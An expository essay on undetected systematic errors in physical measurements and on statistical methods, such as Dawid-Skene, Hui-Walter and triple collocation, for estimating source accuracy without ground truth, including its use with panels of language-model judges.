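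In the 2000s, one group published measurements and a new calculation that differed significantly from the accepted value of the shift. Dumé (2006), in *Atomic clocks feel the heat*, reports that estimates varied by about 10% between groups. Further calculations then supported the original figure, but physicists wanted to observe the shift directly, which required clocks at very different temperatures.

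Jefferts, Heavner and colleagues (2014), in *High-Accuracy Measurement of the Blackbody Radiation Frequency Shift*, compared three clocks to measure how much thermal radiation shifts a clock's frequency. One clock at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) operated at 317 K, a second NIST clock at 81 K, and one in Turin at 89 K. Cooling a clock from 317 to 81 K makes the shift about 240 times smaller, so the cold clocks were almost free of it. In 15 rounds of measurement over three years, the warm clock ran slower than the cold ones by 21.74 ± 0.20 parts in 10¹⁵. This implies a shift of (1.719 ± 0.016) × 10⁻¹⁴ at 300 K, compared with (1.710 ± 0.006) × 10⁻¹⁴ from the best calculation.

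The three clocks had nearly identical microwave parts. Jefferts and colleagues counted this as an advantage, since errors from those parts would largely cancel when they subtracted one clock's frequency from another's. But this also means the comparison would not have revealed those errors.

### The prototype kilogram

From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder in a safe near Paris. BIPM kept official copies of this prototype, and other countries had their own. According to a caption BIPM supplied for EurekAlert!'s *the International Prototype of the Kilogram*, the copies appeared to grow heavier than the prototype over the years, and "No one really knows why." After about a century, the typical difference was around 50 micrograms, or 50 parts in a billion.

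Unlike with the other errors, the measurements here disagreed openly. But weighing a copy against the prototype gives only the difference between their masses. If the copy has gained 50 micrograms relative to the prototype, the copy may have gained 50, the prototype may have lost 50, or both may have gained, the copy by 50 more. The definition made this worse by fixing the prototype's mass at exactly one kilogram, so if the prototype lost metal, the official mass of everything else rose.

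Comparison could also miss a change that all the objects shared. Before the kilogram's redefinition, BIPM cleaned the prototype and its six official copies. Cleaning removed about 17 micrograms from the prototype and about 15 from the cylinders on average, with little variation. All seven had picked up nearly the same amount of dirt, so weighing them against each other before cleaning would have revealed almost none of it. After cleaning, the differences between the prototype and its copies had changed by only 1 microgram on average since around 1990. The earlier drift had apparently stopped, but that did not explain what had caused it.

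Since May 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, a quantity from quantum physics. A laboratory can link a mass to this constant with a Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force and measures that force using quantum electrical standards. It can also count the atoms in a sphere of nearly pure silicon-28 by measuring the sphere's size and the spacing of its atoms. BIPM (2025) describes a comparison of kilograms from ten institutes, of which six used Kibble balances, one used a related device called a joule balance, and three used silicon spheres. A fault shared by all the Kibble balances would not necessarily affect the sphere measurements.

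With these methods, scientists can now tell whether a particular cylinder is gaining or losing mass, but they cannot measure what it weighed in 1889. They also chose the Planck constant's official value so that the new kilogram would match the prototype's mass at the time of the redefinition. So nobody knows how much of the 50-microgram divergence came from a change in the prototype itself.

### Ocean temperatures before 1930

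In the early twentieth century, sailors usually measured sea temperature by hauling up a bucket of water and putting a thermometer in it. The water cools by evaporation while it sits on deck, and it cools faster in a canvas bucket than in a better-insulated wooden one. Climate scientists corrected for this cooling, but three standard records of sea temperature, from Britain, the United States and Japan, all still showed an unusually cold ocean between about 1900 and 1930.

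The agreement among the three records was weak evidence, as *Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations* (Sippel, Kent and colleagues, 2024) explains. All three draw on the same collection of ships' reports, and their corrections use similar methods. These methods assume that the bias changes smoothly over time, so they cannot follow a rapid change in the mix of countries whose ships were reporting.

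Sippel and colleagues estimated the global average temperature twice, once from land stations alone and once from ocean reports alone. Neither source covers the whole globe, so they used climate model simulations, in which the global average is known, to fit formulas that estimate it from temperatures at only some locations. They fitted a separate formula for each month's coverage. The formula for land in June 1895, for example, used 296 grid cells. They then applied the formulas to the real measurements.

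The land-based and ocean-based estimates agree closely on long-term warming. Between 1850–1900 and 2011–2020, the globe warmed by 1.06 °C according to the land data and 1.10 °C according to the ocean data. But from 1900 to 1930, the ocean-based estimate was on average about 0.26 °C colder than the land-based one. Natural variation in 602 simulations could not account for a gap that large and lasting.

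To check whether the gap came from an error in the land record, Sippel and colleagues compared that record with corals, tree rings and other natural records, which generally matched it. Night-time air temperatures measured on ships also showed the cold period, but only until about 1915. Existing corrections had raised the ocean-based estimate by about 0.34 °C between 1900 and 1940, while corrections inferred from coastal weather stations raised it by about 0.70 °C.

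A likely cause of the cold readings was that American instructions required observers to leave the thermometer in the water on deck for at least three minutes before reading it, which gave the water time to cool. Reports thought to be mainly American were colder than those from any other source. Sippel and colleagues conclude that a bias of a few tenths of a degree probably explains part of the gap. They do not rule out that all the climate models lack some process that would let land and ocean temperatures diverge for decades.

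The ocean reports themselves have since provided evidence for the bias that doesn't rely on land temperatures. The type of bucket affects how much the measured temperature varies between day and night. Chan, Gebbie and Huybers (2025) used this variation to work out when ships changed buckets, and found that canvas had mostly replaced wood by the early 1900s, two decades earlier than scientists had commonly assumed.

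*DCENT-I* (Chan, 2026) describes a global temperature record with corrections for the cold bias. In *Biases in Historical SSTs Propagate to Key Metrics of Radiative Balance*, Lenssen, Chan and colleagues (2026) put that record's ocean temperatures into an atmospheric model and got more realistic temperature trends over land than with the older American record. This supports the corrections less than it appears to, because DCENT-I's developers had used land and ocean data to calibrate each other.

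### What it took to find them

The measurements that exposed these errors also had errors, but from different causes. Measurements of X-ray wavelengths did not depend on the viscosity of air, as the oil-drop measurements did, and weather stations did not take temperatures from buckets of seawater, as ships did. A few measurements of another kind were much more useful than another thousand oil drops or ships' reports would have been.

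A second method shows that something is wrong, but often not where. To find out where, researchers needed a theory of how the instrument turns the quantity they want into a reading and what else can affect that reading. Millikan's formula pointed to viscosity, and the physics of evaporation pointed to buckets. For the clocks, physicists had the theory first and used it to choose which condition to change. There is still no accepted explanation for why the kilogram cylinders drifted.

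Some of this work required no new measurements. Itano and colleagues calculated the clocks' error from other people's existing results, and Sippel and colleagues reanalysed existing records with existing simulations. A model with the same material in its corpus could in principle have done either, but it could not have found the error in the electron's charge while the only published X-ray wavelengths depended on Millikan's result.

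### How often experts miss an error

Nobody can count the errors that remain hidden, but we can check how well scientists have judged their own uncertainty in the past. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, did this for quantities such as the speed of light by comparing older values with newer, more precise ones. They used a surprise index, the fraction of new results that lie more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations from the old result. If the stated uncertainties were right and the errors followed a normal distribution, the index would be about 2%. They found that the real errors were consistently larger than physicists had allowed for.

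Some of the errors were several times larger than the stated uncertainty. Birge's 1929 value for the electron's charge was off by nearly seven times its uncertainty. In 1941 he gave the speed of light as 299,776 kilometres per second, with an uncertainty of 4. The modern value is 299,792.458, which differs from his by more than four times that uncertainty.

In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, Youden observed that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by many times the error either had estimated. A laboratory usually estimates its error from the scatter of repeated measurements made under carefully controlled conditions, so the estimate misses any error caused by something that stays the same each time.

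The same overconfidence appears outside physics. When psychologists ask people for a range they are 98% sure contains some quantity, the true value typically falls outside it 20% to 45% of the time.

Even the surprise index misses errors that the old and new measurements share, because it uses the newer value as the true one.

### The Birge ratio

Birge also gave his name to a way of checking whether a set of measurements agree as well as their stated uncertainties imply. For N independent measurements xᵢ with uncertainties uᵢ, the Birge ratio is

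R = √[ Σ((xᵢ − x̄)/uᵢ)² / (N − 1) ]

Here x̄ is the average of the measurements, each weighted by 1/uᵢ². If the uncertainties are right, R should be close to 1. A much larger value means the results are more scattered than expected from their stated uncertainties.

One example involves three measurements of the gravitational constant, G, which sets the strength of gravity between any two masses. The first two are from *Recent measurements of the gravitational constant as a function of time* (2015), and the third is from Physics Today's *Another close look at big G*. All three are in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻².

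| Laboratory | G | Uncertainty | Distance from the average, in uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Zürich, 2006 | 6.67425 | 0.00012 | −0.9 |
| HUST, China, 2009 | 6.67349 | 0.00018 | −4.8 |
| BIPM, 2013 | 6.67545 | 0.00018 | +6.1 |

The weighted average is 6.67435. The squared distances add up to about 61. Dividing by 2 and taking the square root gives a Birge ratio of 5.5, so at least some of the stated uncertainties must be far too small.

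A good Birge ratio is less informative than a bad one, because it can't reveal an error that all the measurements share. SciPython lists four X-ray values for the electron's charge from between 1931 and 1935. Their ratio is about 0.7, so they agree slightly better than expected. If a fault in the gratings had made all four values 0.01 units higher, their average would also have been 0.01 higher. Each value's distance from the average would have been the same, and so would the ratio. We know from later measurements, not from the ratio, that these four values are nearly right.

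### The gravitational constant

Measurements of the gravitational constant, G, clearly disagree, but nobody knows why. *Measurements of the Newtonian constant of gravitation, G* (Rothleitner and Schlamminger, 2017) reports a Birge ratio of about five for more than a dozen precise measurements from three decades. The ratio should be close to one if the stated uncertainties account for the scatter. *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (Kumar, 2026) gives a ratio of 3.6 for the 16 measurements behind the officially recommended value, after allowing for known correlations between experiments.

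CODATA, the committee that recommends values of the physical constants, multiplies all 16 uncertainties by 3.9 to make the results compatible, without finding out which are wrong. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, discusses whether a stated uncertainty should favour safety or precision, which is the choice behind such decisions.

BIPM's own result for the gravitational constant shows how far agreement within one laboratory can mislead. Its physicists hung small masses from a thin metal strip and measured the pull of larger masses nearby, once by letting the strip twist and once by holding it still with an electric force. Both methods used the same balance and masses. The two results agreed, but their combined value was 241 parts per million above the one CODATA had recommended in 2010, a gap about nine times the BIPM result's stated uncertainty.

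At NIST, Stephan Schlamminger and colleagues spent ten years repeating the BIPM experiment. Schlamminger worried that he might unconsciously steer his result toward the French one, so a colleague subtracted a secret number from some of the measured masses and sealed the number in an envelope. According to NIST, Schlamminger nearly opened the envelope in 2022 but stopped when he realised he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He opened it at a conference in July 2024. The team published its value, 6.67387, in April 2026. It is 0.0235% below the French result, a gap almost nine times the uncertainty BIPM had stated.

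Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* reports that the small amount of air left in the vacuum chamber can affect the result, which the earlier experiment had not accounted for. But the NIST team has not been able to explain the whole difference between the two results. The new value is closer to CODATA's, as Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down* reports, but that alone does not make it right.

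The NIST experiment may also have its own systematic error. The team used copper masses and then sapphire masses to see whether the material mattered. Kumar's figures suggest that the results differ at this level of precision, although NIST describes them as virtually identical. When an electric force held the strip still, copper gave 6.67364 and sapphire 6.67264, a difference of 150 parts per million, while the stated uncertainties are 23 and 38. The four combinations of material and method have a Birge ratio of about 2.9.

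Kumar found that the two methods disagreed about the torque, or twisting force, from gravity by roughly the same amount with copper and with sapphire, about 1.9 piconewton metres. The torque itself was about 31,190 piconewton metres with copper and 13,980 with sapphire, so if one method had misread every torque by the same percentage, the gap should have been more than twice as large with copper. A constant offset fits the data much better than a proportional error, and it would distort G by about 61 parts per million with copper and 137 with sapphire.

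The NIST team varied the size of the quantity they were measuring, which made it possible to tell a constant error from a proportional one without knowing the true value of G. But the pattern does not show which method is wrong, and an offset this small could account for only part of the difference of 235 parts per million between NIST and BIPM.

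## When can statistics recover the truth from disagreeing sources?

Each laboratory in the dispute over the gravitational constant measured a single quantity, so the results show that at least one is wrong but not which ones. When sources answer many of the same questions, we can sometimes calculate how accurate each source is from how often each pair agrees, even without knowing the correct answers.

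### Three sources and no answer key

Suppose three almanacs each answer the same few thousand yes/no questions. Write yes as +1 and no as −1, and let t be the right answer to a question. The first almanac's vote is then v₁ = c₁t, where c₁ is +1 if the almanac is right and −1 if it is wrong. Now multiply the votes of two almanacs:

v₁v₂ = c₁c₂t² = c₁c₂

The truth, t, cancels out of the product because t² is 1 whichever answer is right. The product is +1 when the two almanacs agree and −1 when they disagree, so anyone can calculate it without knowing t.

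If an almanac is right with probability p, the average of its c is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Call this a. It is 1 for a perfect source and 0 for one that tosses a coin. We need two assumptions about the errors. The first is conditional independence: given the right answer, one almanac's mistake tells us nothing about whether another is mistaken. The second is that each almanac errs equally often on questions whose answer is yes and on questions whose answer is no. The average product for each pair, written E, is then

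E₁₂ = a₁a₂, E₁₃ = a₁a₃, E₂₃ = a₂a₃

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only a₁:

a₁² = E₁₂E₁₃ / E₂₃

If the almanacs are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, their values of a are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the questions, so the average products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Someone who sees only these products can calculate a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so a₁ is 0.8 and the first almanac is right 90% of the time. The same calculation works for the other two.

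We can use the accuracies to decide how much weight to give each vote. Suppose the second and third almanacs agree with each other and contradict the first. If yes and no are equally common, the odds that the pair is right are 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 to 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 28 to 27, which is almost even. If the first almanac were 95% accurate, we should believe it over the other two, at odds of about 2 to 1.

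### What the calculation needs

Two sources are too few to determine how accurate each one is. If we know only that a₁a₂ = 0.48, the accuracies could be 90% and 80%, or 98% and 75%. A third source adds one unknown and two equations.

The third source's answers must also be correlated with the truth. If it answers at random, E₁₃ and E₂₃ are both zero and the formula becomes 0/0. A source that is right 51% of the time is hardly more useful, because its products with the first two almanacs would average 0.016 and 0.012, while chance shifts an average over 1,000 questions by about 0.03.

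Even with three good sources, the formula gives only the square of a₁, so a₁ could be 0.8 or −0.8. Almanacs that were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as ours do. To choose between the two solutions, we have to assume that at least one source is right more often than wrong. The signs of the others then follow from the products.

This assumption is safe for most subjects, but much less safe for questions about popular misconceptions, such as those in TruthfulQA. If most sources gave the popular answer to most of the questions, the calculation would label the misconceptions as true and give the highest estimated accuracies to the sources that repeated them most often.

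Conditional independence is the hardest condition to meet. If two almanacs copy each other's mistakes, they agree more often than their accuracy warrants, so the formula overestimates the accuracy of both and underestimates that of the third.

### Dawid and Skene's model

Real sources often make one kind of mistake more than another. A cautious doctor may miss few cases of a disease but raise many false alarms. Dawid and Skene (1979) allowed for this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, which models errors in patients' records, where the true answer is often unavailable.

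Their model gives every rater a table of probabilities. For each true category, the table contains the chance that the rater will give each possible answer. Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter in the manual of a statistical programming language, writes the model out. If π_k is the share of items whose true category is k, and θ_{j,k}(y) is the probability that rater j answers y to such an item, then

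P(true category is k, given the answers) ∝ π_k × θ_{1,k}(y₁) × θ_{2,k}(y₂) × … × θ_{J,k}(y_J)

Multiplying the probabilities is legitimate only if the raters' errors are conditionally independent.

We know neither the truth nor the entries in the tables, so the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess at the truth, such as the majority vote. It counts each rater's mistakes against that guess to fill in the tables, then uses the tables and this formula to work out the probable truth about each item. It then repeats both steps with the new estimates.

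Suppose the current estimate is that 30% of patients have had a certain symptom, and that three doctors record it at these rates:

| Doctor | Says yes when the truth is yes | Says yes when the truth is no |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 |

For one patient, doctors A and C say yes and B says no. In the expectation step, yes gets a weight of 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0648 and no gets 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.0504. The probability that the patient had the symptom is therefore 0.0648 / 0.1152, or about 56%. It is only a little above half, even though two of the three doctors say yes, because C often raises false alarms and B rarely does.

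In the maximisation step, this patient counts as 0.56 of a yes and 0.44 of a no. Doctor B's no adds 0.56 to B's count of missed cases and 0.44 to B's count of correct noes. Summing these fractions over all patients gives new tables and a new value to replace the 30%, and the two steps repeat until the numbers barely change.

EM's starting point can decide its answer, whereas the starting error soon stopped mattering when scientists corrected the gas thermometer with its own readings. Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure" way of finding the best fit, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Spectral Methods Meet EM*, note that the function it maximises is not convex, which makes the method's performance hard to guarantee. EM improves the fit step by step, and it can stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

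At least two peaks are always equally high, because swapping the categories and rewriting every table to match fits the answers just as well. Starting from the majority vote usually leads to the solution in which the majority is mostly right. Another way to choose is to start with the expectation that raters do better than chance. Stan's suggested settings for yes/no questions amount to an initial expectation that a rater will be right five times in six.

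### Two tests in two populations

Two sources can be enough if both report on the same two groups. Hui and Walter (1980) proved this in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* for two medical tests applied to two populations with different rates of a disease.

Two yes/no tests have four possible combinations of results. The shares of people with each combination must add up to one, so each population provides three independent numbers. The unknowns are four error rates, a false-positive and a false-negative rate for each test, plus the prevalence of the disease in each population. One population gives three numbers for five unknowns, and two populations give six numbers for six unknowns. The tests must have the same error rates in both populations, or the second would add four more unknowns. The prevalences must also differ, or the second population would add no new information.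 By the same counting, three tests are enough in a single population, and one test is never enough, no matter how many populations are tested.

Hui and Walter applied the method to the Mantoux and Tine tests for tuberculosis, using results from a school district in the southern United States and from the Missouri State Sanatorium:

| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
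| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

From these eight counts they estimated that 2.7% of the people in the first group and 71.7% in the second had the disease. They also estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. An earlier study had given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by growing the bacteria in a laboratory. In that study, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% of cases and the Tine test 3.3%. The miss rates estimated without knowing who had the disease were very close to those measured in patients known to have it.

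The counts fit a second solution equally well, in which 97.3% of the people in the school district have tuberculosis, only 28.3% of those in the sanatorium do, and both tests are nearly always wrong. The counts don't rule this solution out, so we reject it because of what we already know about schools and sanatoriums.

The independence assumption is harder to justify in this example. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but Mantoux and Tine are both skin tests that count a hard swelling on the arm as a positive. Someone whose skin swelled for another reason could have tested falsely positive on both. The comparison with the 362 patients couldn't reveal such false positives, because all of those patients had tuberculosis.

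Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, use the same method to check machine-learning predictions, and their equations show why it works. Let μ be the prevalence in a group, and let δ be the difference between a test's rate of positives among people with the disease and its rate among people without it. Then

change in positive rate between groups = δ × change in μ

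covariance of the two tests within a group = δ₁δ₂ × μ(1 − μ)

The covariance measures how much more often the tests are positive together than if their results were unrelated. The first equation gives the ratio of δ₁ to δ₂. In the tuberculosis data, the Mantoux rate was 66.2 percentage points higher in the sanatorium than in the schools, and the Tine rate was 65.7 points higher, so the two tests distinguish the sick from the healthy almost equally well. The covariances in the two groups determine the remaining unknowns.

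Hanada and Futami use two unreliable annotators instead of two tests, and the examples a model scored high and those it scored low instead of two populations. The scores can be inaccurate as long as the two groups contain different shares of true positives. But the annotators' error rates must not depend on the score, and in practice they might. For example, a blurry scan can easily get both a middling score from the model and a wrong label from a doctor.

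### Measurements and triple collocation

For quantities such as wind speed, the counterpart of the three-almanac calculation is triple collocation. Stoffelen (1998), in *Toward the true near-surface wind speed*, introduced it to compare winds measured by buoys, winds inferred from satellite radar and winds from a weather model. Suppose for now that the three are on the same scale, so each reading is the true value plus an error: x₁ = t + e₁, and likewise for the others. Then

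(x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₃) = (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₃) = e₁² − e₁e₂ − e₁e₃ + e₂e₃

The truth cancels out of each difference. If the errors average zero and are independent of one another, the last three terms average zero over many readings. This leaves the average of e₁², which is the error variance of the first source.

People who compare clocks use a version known as the three-cornered hat. If D₁₂ is the average squared difference between sources 1 and 2, then

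error variance of source 1 = ½(D₁₂ + D₁₃ − D₂₃)

Suppose three instruments measure the same quantity, with independent random errors whose standard deviations are 1, 2 and 3. The average squared difference is 1 + 4 = 5 between the first and second, 1 + 9 = 10 between the first and third, and 4 + 9 = 13 between the second and third. Half of 5 + 10 − 13 is 1, which is the first instrument's error variance.

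The sources used for comparison can be much worse than the one under test. *A Method for Estimating the Frequency Stability of an Individual Oscillator* (Gray and Allan, 1974) simulated 800 days of readings from eight atomic clocks, one of them about ten times steadier from day to day than the other seven. Comparisons between pairs of clocks were enough to recover the best clock's stability. The other clocks' noise makes the estimate less certain and can even make the estimated variance negative, which is impossible for a true variance.

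Real instruments differ in scale as well as in noise, so they need calibrating first. Vogelzang and Stoffelen (2012), in *Triple collocation*, choose one instrument as the reference and adjust the offset and stretch of the other two to match it. If C₁₂ is the covariance of instruments 1 and 2, and C₁₁ is the total variance of instrument 1's readings, then

error variance of instrument 1 = C₁₁ − C₁₂C₁₃ / C₂₃

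The fraction has the same form as the one for the almanacs. Here it gives the variance of the true wind speed, and the rest of the instrument's variance is noise.

Vogelzang and Stoffelen list an unbiased reference instrument among the assumptions of triple collocation, but the method can't test this assumption. If all three instruments read too high by the same amount b, then b cancels out of every difference between them, since (x₁ + b) − (x₂ + b) = x₁ − x₂. If three sources were all 2 units too high and had random errors with a standard deviation of 5, triple collocation would correctly estimate the standard deviation but would not detect the shared bias.

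An error that only two of the three sources share can be worse, because it can make the third look bad. Rieckh and Anthes (2018), in *Evaluating two methods of estimating error variances using simulated data sets*, give a formula for how biases b₁, b₂ and b₃ change the three-cornered hat's estimate for source 1. It can be factored as

change in estimated error variance = (b₁ − b₂)(b₁ − b₃)

If the first source is unbiased and the other two are both 2 units too high, the error estimate for the first source rises by 4. The estimates for the two biased sources don't change, so the only unbiased source appears to be the least accurate. Calibrating the sources first would prevent this, but using a biased source as the reference would also shift the unbiased source's readings up by 2.

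Adding sources does not remove the need for assumptions. Zwieback, Scipal and colleagues point out in *Structural and statistical properties of the collocation technique for error characterization* (2012) that five perfect sensors would all give the same readings, but so would five sensors with large, identical errors. M sources have M(M + 1)/2 unknown error variances and covariances, and comparing the sources determines only M(M − 1)/2 independent combinations of them. Five sources leave 5 of 15 undetermined, and a hundred leave 100 of 5,050. The usual way to fill the gap is to assume that some pairs of sources have uncorrelated errors, which sets those covariances to zero.

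### Language models as judges

Developers now use these methods on language models that grade other models' answers. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) describes an experiment with 20 such judges, which compared answers without being told which models had written them. The researchers included both weak and strong judges so that they could fit a statistical model of how judges differ.

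*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies a Dawid-Skene model to the yes/no verdicts of a panel of judges. The paper has no gold labels (trusted human answers) to show which of the model's two mirror-image solutions is right, so it uses the one that agrees better with the majority votes. It also considers a simpler warning sign, the amount of disagreement among the judges, which is zero when they are unanimous, even when they are all wrong.

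Dawid and Skene's model can also be unsuited to the task. It sorts items into separate categories, but the quality of an essay varies continuously. *AGORA* (2026) proves that in such cases, even with unlimited data, the model may be no more accurate than a simple average of the judges' scores.

Asking one model the same question several times is easier than assembling a panel. Zhang and Martinez (2026) tested this practice with seven models in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. Each model judged whether 250 answers to reasoning questions matched reference answers, repeating each judgment ten times under each of three prompts. If the ten verdicts were conditionally independent, three per item would be enough to identify the model's error rates, provided it accepted right answers more often than wrong ones.

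That condition is weaker than the one a majority vote needs. With one of the prompts, the smallest model accepted about 88% of the right answers and 79% of the wrong ones. A majority vote among its verdicts would therefore accept most of the wrong answers, but the 9-point gap is enough in principle to estimate both rates. That gap is too small to show reliably which answers are right, and Zhang and Martinez found that adding some gold labels did not fix this.

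The verdicts were far from independent, because a model that misjudges an answer once tends to misjudge it again. On the half-right, half-wrong part of the test, ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A statistical model that assumed independence underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, and its 95% intervals for the rate of accepting wrong answers never contained the value calculated from human labels. Adding a parameter for the correlation between verdicts raised the share of intervals containing the right value to 90% on the half-right, half-wrong questions, but estimating that parameter reliably takes at least five verdicts per item.

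Without labels, even the improved model fails if a judge accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, because it swaps right and wrong answers. If some of the items have gold labels, the model works with two verdicts per item, even for a judge like this.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) takes a stricter view of some related statistics, the reliability coefficients used for exams. It concludes that answering any question about the judge itself requires either gold labels or a study of how its verdicts change when the prompt is reworded. Without either, the coefficients describe only the test questions and the grading checklist. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) does assume a small supply of labels, and examines whether they are better used to calibrate every judge or to select a smaller panel.

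A model that has only a corpus can label some claims as true or false by checking sums and proofs, and so learn which sources get these right. To use that as evidence about the same sources' claims on history or medicine, it would have to assume that reliability in one subject carries over to another.

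## What can be concluded when the sources may share their errors?

A model can check few of the claims in a corpus by arithmetic or proof. For the rest, its main evidence is how often the sources agree. The three-source formula can estimate each source's accuracy from those agreement rates, but only if the sources make their mistakes independently. If one source has copied another, the formula can rank a less accurate source above a more accurate one.

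Suppose an encyclopedia answers 70% of a set of yes/no questions correctly. A second encyclopedia has copied all its answers, and an independently written atlas gets 90% right. The two encyclopedias always agree, so their average product is 1. The atlas agrees with each of them on 66% of the questions, so the average product is 0.32. The formula then gives

encyclopedias: a² = 1 × 0.32 / 0.32 = 1

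atlas: a² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 1 = 0.1024, so a = 0.32

These values correspond to accuracies of 100% for the encyclopedias and 66% for the atlas. Someone who trusted these figures would side with the encyclopedias in every disagreement and be right 70% of the time, but they would be right 90% of the time if they followed the atlas alone.

Even partial copying can distort the formula's estimates. If the second encyclopedia copies only a fifth of its answers from the first and works out the rest with the same 70% accuracy, the formula estimates the encyclopedias' accuracy at about 79% and the atlas's at about 78%.

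Shared errors can't be detected from the answers alone. Two perfect encyclopedias and an atlas that was right 66% of the time would produce the same pattern of agreement. Three yes/no sources provide seven independent numbers, and the usual model has seven unknowns, so no data are left to test the model. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the formulas for medical tests and concludes that they "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

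Knowing each source's true accuracy does not solve the problem either. Suppose three copies of the 70% encyclopedia say yes, the 90% atlas says no, and the two answers were equally likely beforehand. Treating the copies as independent gives odds of 0.7³ × 0.1 to 0.3³ × 0.9, or 343 to 243 in favour of yes. But the copies are one source, so the correct odds of yes are 0.7 × 0.1 to 0.3 × 0.9, or 7 to 27, and the answer is probably no.

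Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that adding more judges need not help. In their construction, every judge is right more often than not, but nearly all of them wrongly answer no on some items whose correct answer is yes. A method that assumes the judges err independently accepts the near-unanimous no and gets these items wrong, however many judges there are. With enough judges, a method that accounts for this pattern would make almost no mistakes, because only items whose correct answer is yes produce such lopsided votes.

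### Why agreement can fit any truth

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows what can be concluded from a panel of language models without assuming anything about how their errors are related. The argument applies to any sources that label claims as true or false.

Let θ be the share of claims that are true. Let p(u) be how often a particular pattern of votes u occurs, such as "yes, yes, no". Let q₁(u) be how often it occurs among true claims and q₀(u) among false ones. Then

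p(u) = θ × q₁(u) + (1 − θ) × q₀(u)

We can observe p but not the two q's. If both q's equal p, the equation becomes p(u) = θ × p(u) + (1 − θ) × p(u), which holds for every θ between 0 and 1. The votes are therefore consistent with any share of the claims being true, from none to all. Adding claims would only let us estimate p more precisely, and adding sources would only make the patterns longer, so neither would tell us θ.

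In this solution the sources vote the same way on true and false claims, as newspapers might if they all reprinted whatever rumours were circulating. When two sources disagree about a claim, one of them must be wrong, but this does not determine how many of the claims are true.

Chen and colleagues show that assuming sources are at least as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one doesn't narrow the range of possible values for θ at all, because the two probabilities could still be equal. Several similar assumptions don't narrow it either, for the same reason. Chen and colleagues also prove that if a method's 95% intervals contain θ at least 95% of the time, whatever the truth, then the method must return the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

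Few people would accept that good reference books are unrelated to the truth, but rejecting that possibility relies on a belief about the books that did not come from counting how many of them agree. To conclude anything more, the reader has to quantify that belief.

### What a known accuracy is worth

Suppose we know from outside evidence that a source endorses at least a fraction a of true claims and rejects at least a fraction b of false ones. If it endorses a fraction w of all claims, two inequalities follow. The true claims it endorses make up at least aθ of the total, so w ≥ aθ. It endorses at most all the true claims and a fraction 1 − b of the false ones, so w ≤ θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b). Rearranging gives

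(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a

With w = 0.6 and a = b = 0.9, between 56% and 67% of the claims are true. If we knew only that a and b were at least 0.6, the range would be 33% to 100%.

The bounds hold however strongly this source's errors are related to those of other sources. They give a range instead of a single estimate because a and b are minimums. If both were exactly 0.9, θ would be 62.5%. Even then, we would know what share of the claims are true but not which ones.

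Chen and colleagues try the method on 1,000 model responses, of which experts had judged 65% to be toxic. GPT-4 labelled 56.2% of them toxic. It was right about 79.5% of the toxic responses and 87.1% of the others, which gives a range of 49.7% to 70.7% for the toxic share. Adding the labels and accuracies of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 does not narrow the range, even when every combination of the three models' labels is taken into account. The less accurate models give wider ranges that contain GPT-4's. The accuracies are estimates from a sample, and allowing for this widens the range to between 46.8% and 74.4%.

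Discarding the names of the sources also limits what can be concluded. With only the number of toxic votes for each response and the models' average accuracy, the possible share of toxic responses ranges from 34.8% to 73.1%. For a larger set of 28,194 responses, the vote counts were all that remained, and we can conclude from them only that at least 55.4% were toxic. A language model has a similar problem when it has absorbed a claim without retaining who made it.

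The accuracies in this example came from the same expert labels that supplied the right answer, so the example illustrates the method but does not show how well it would perform on new material.

### When different error structures fit equally well

Statisticians often allow errors to be related but assume a particular form for the relationship. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, found that if the assumed form is wrong, estimates of the accuracy of diagnostic tests and of how common the disease is can be biased. They also found that with only a few tests, comparing how well different forms fit the data may not reveal which is right.

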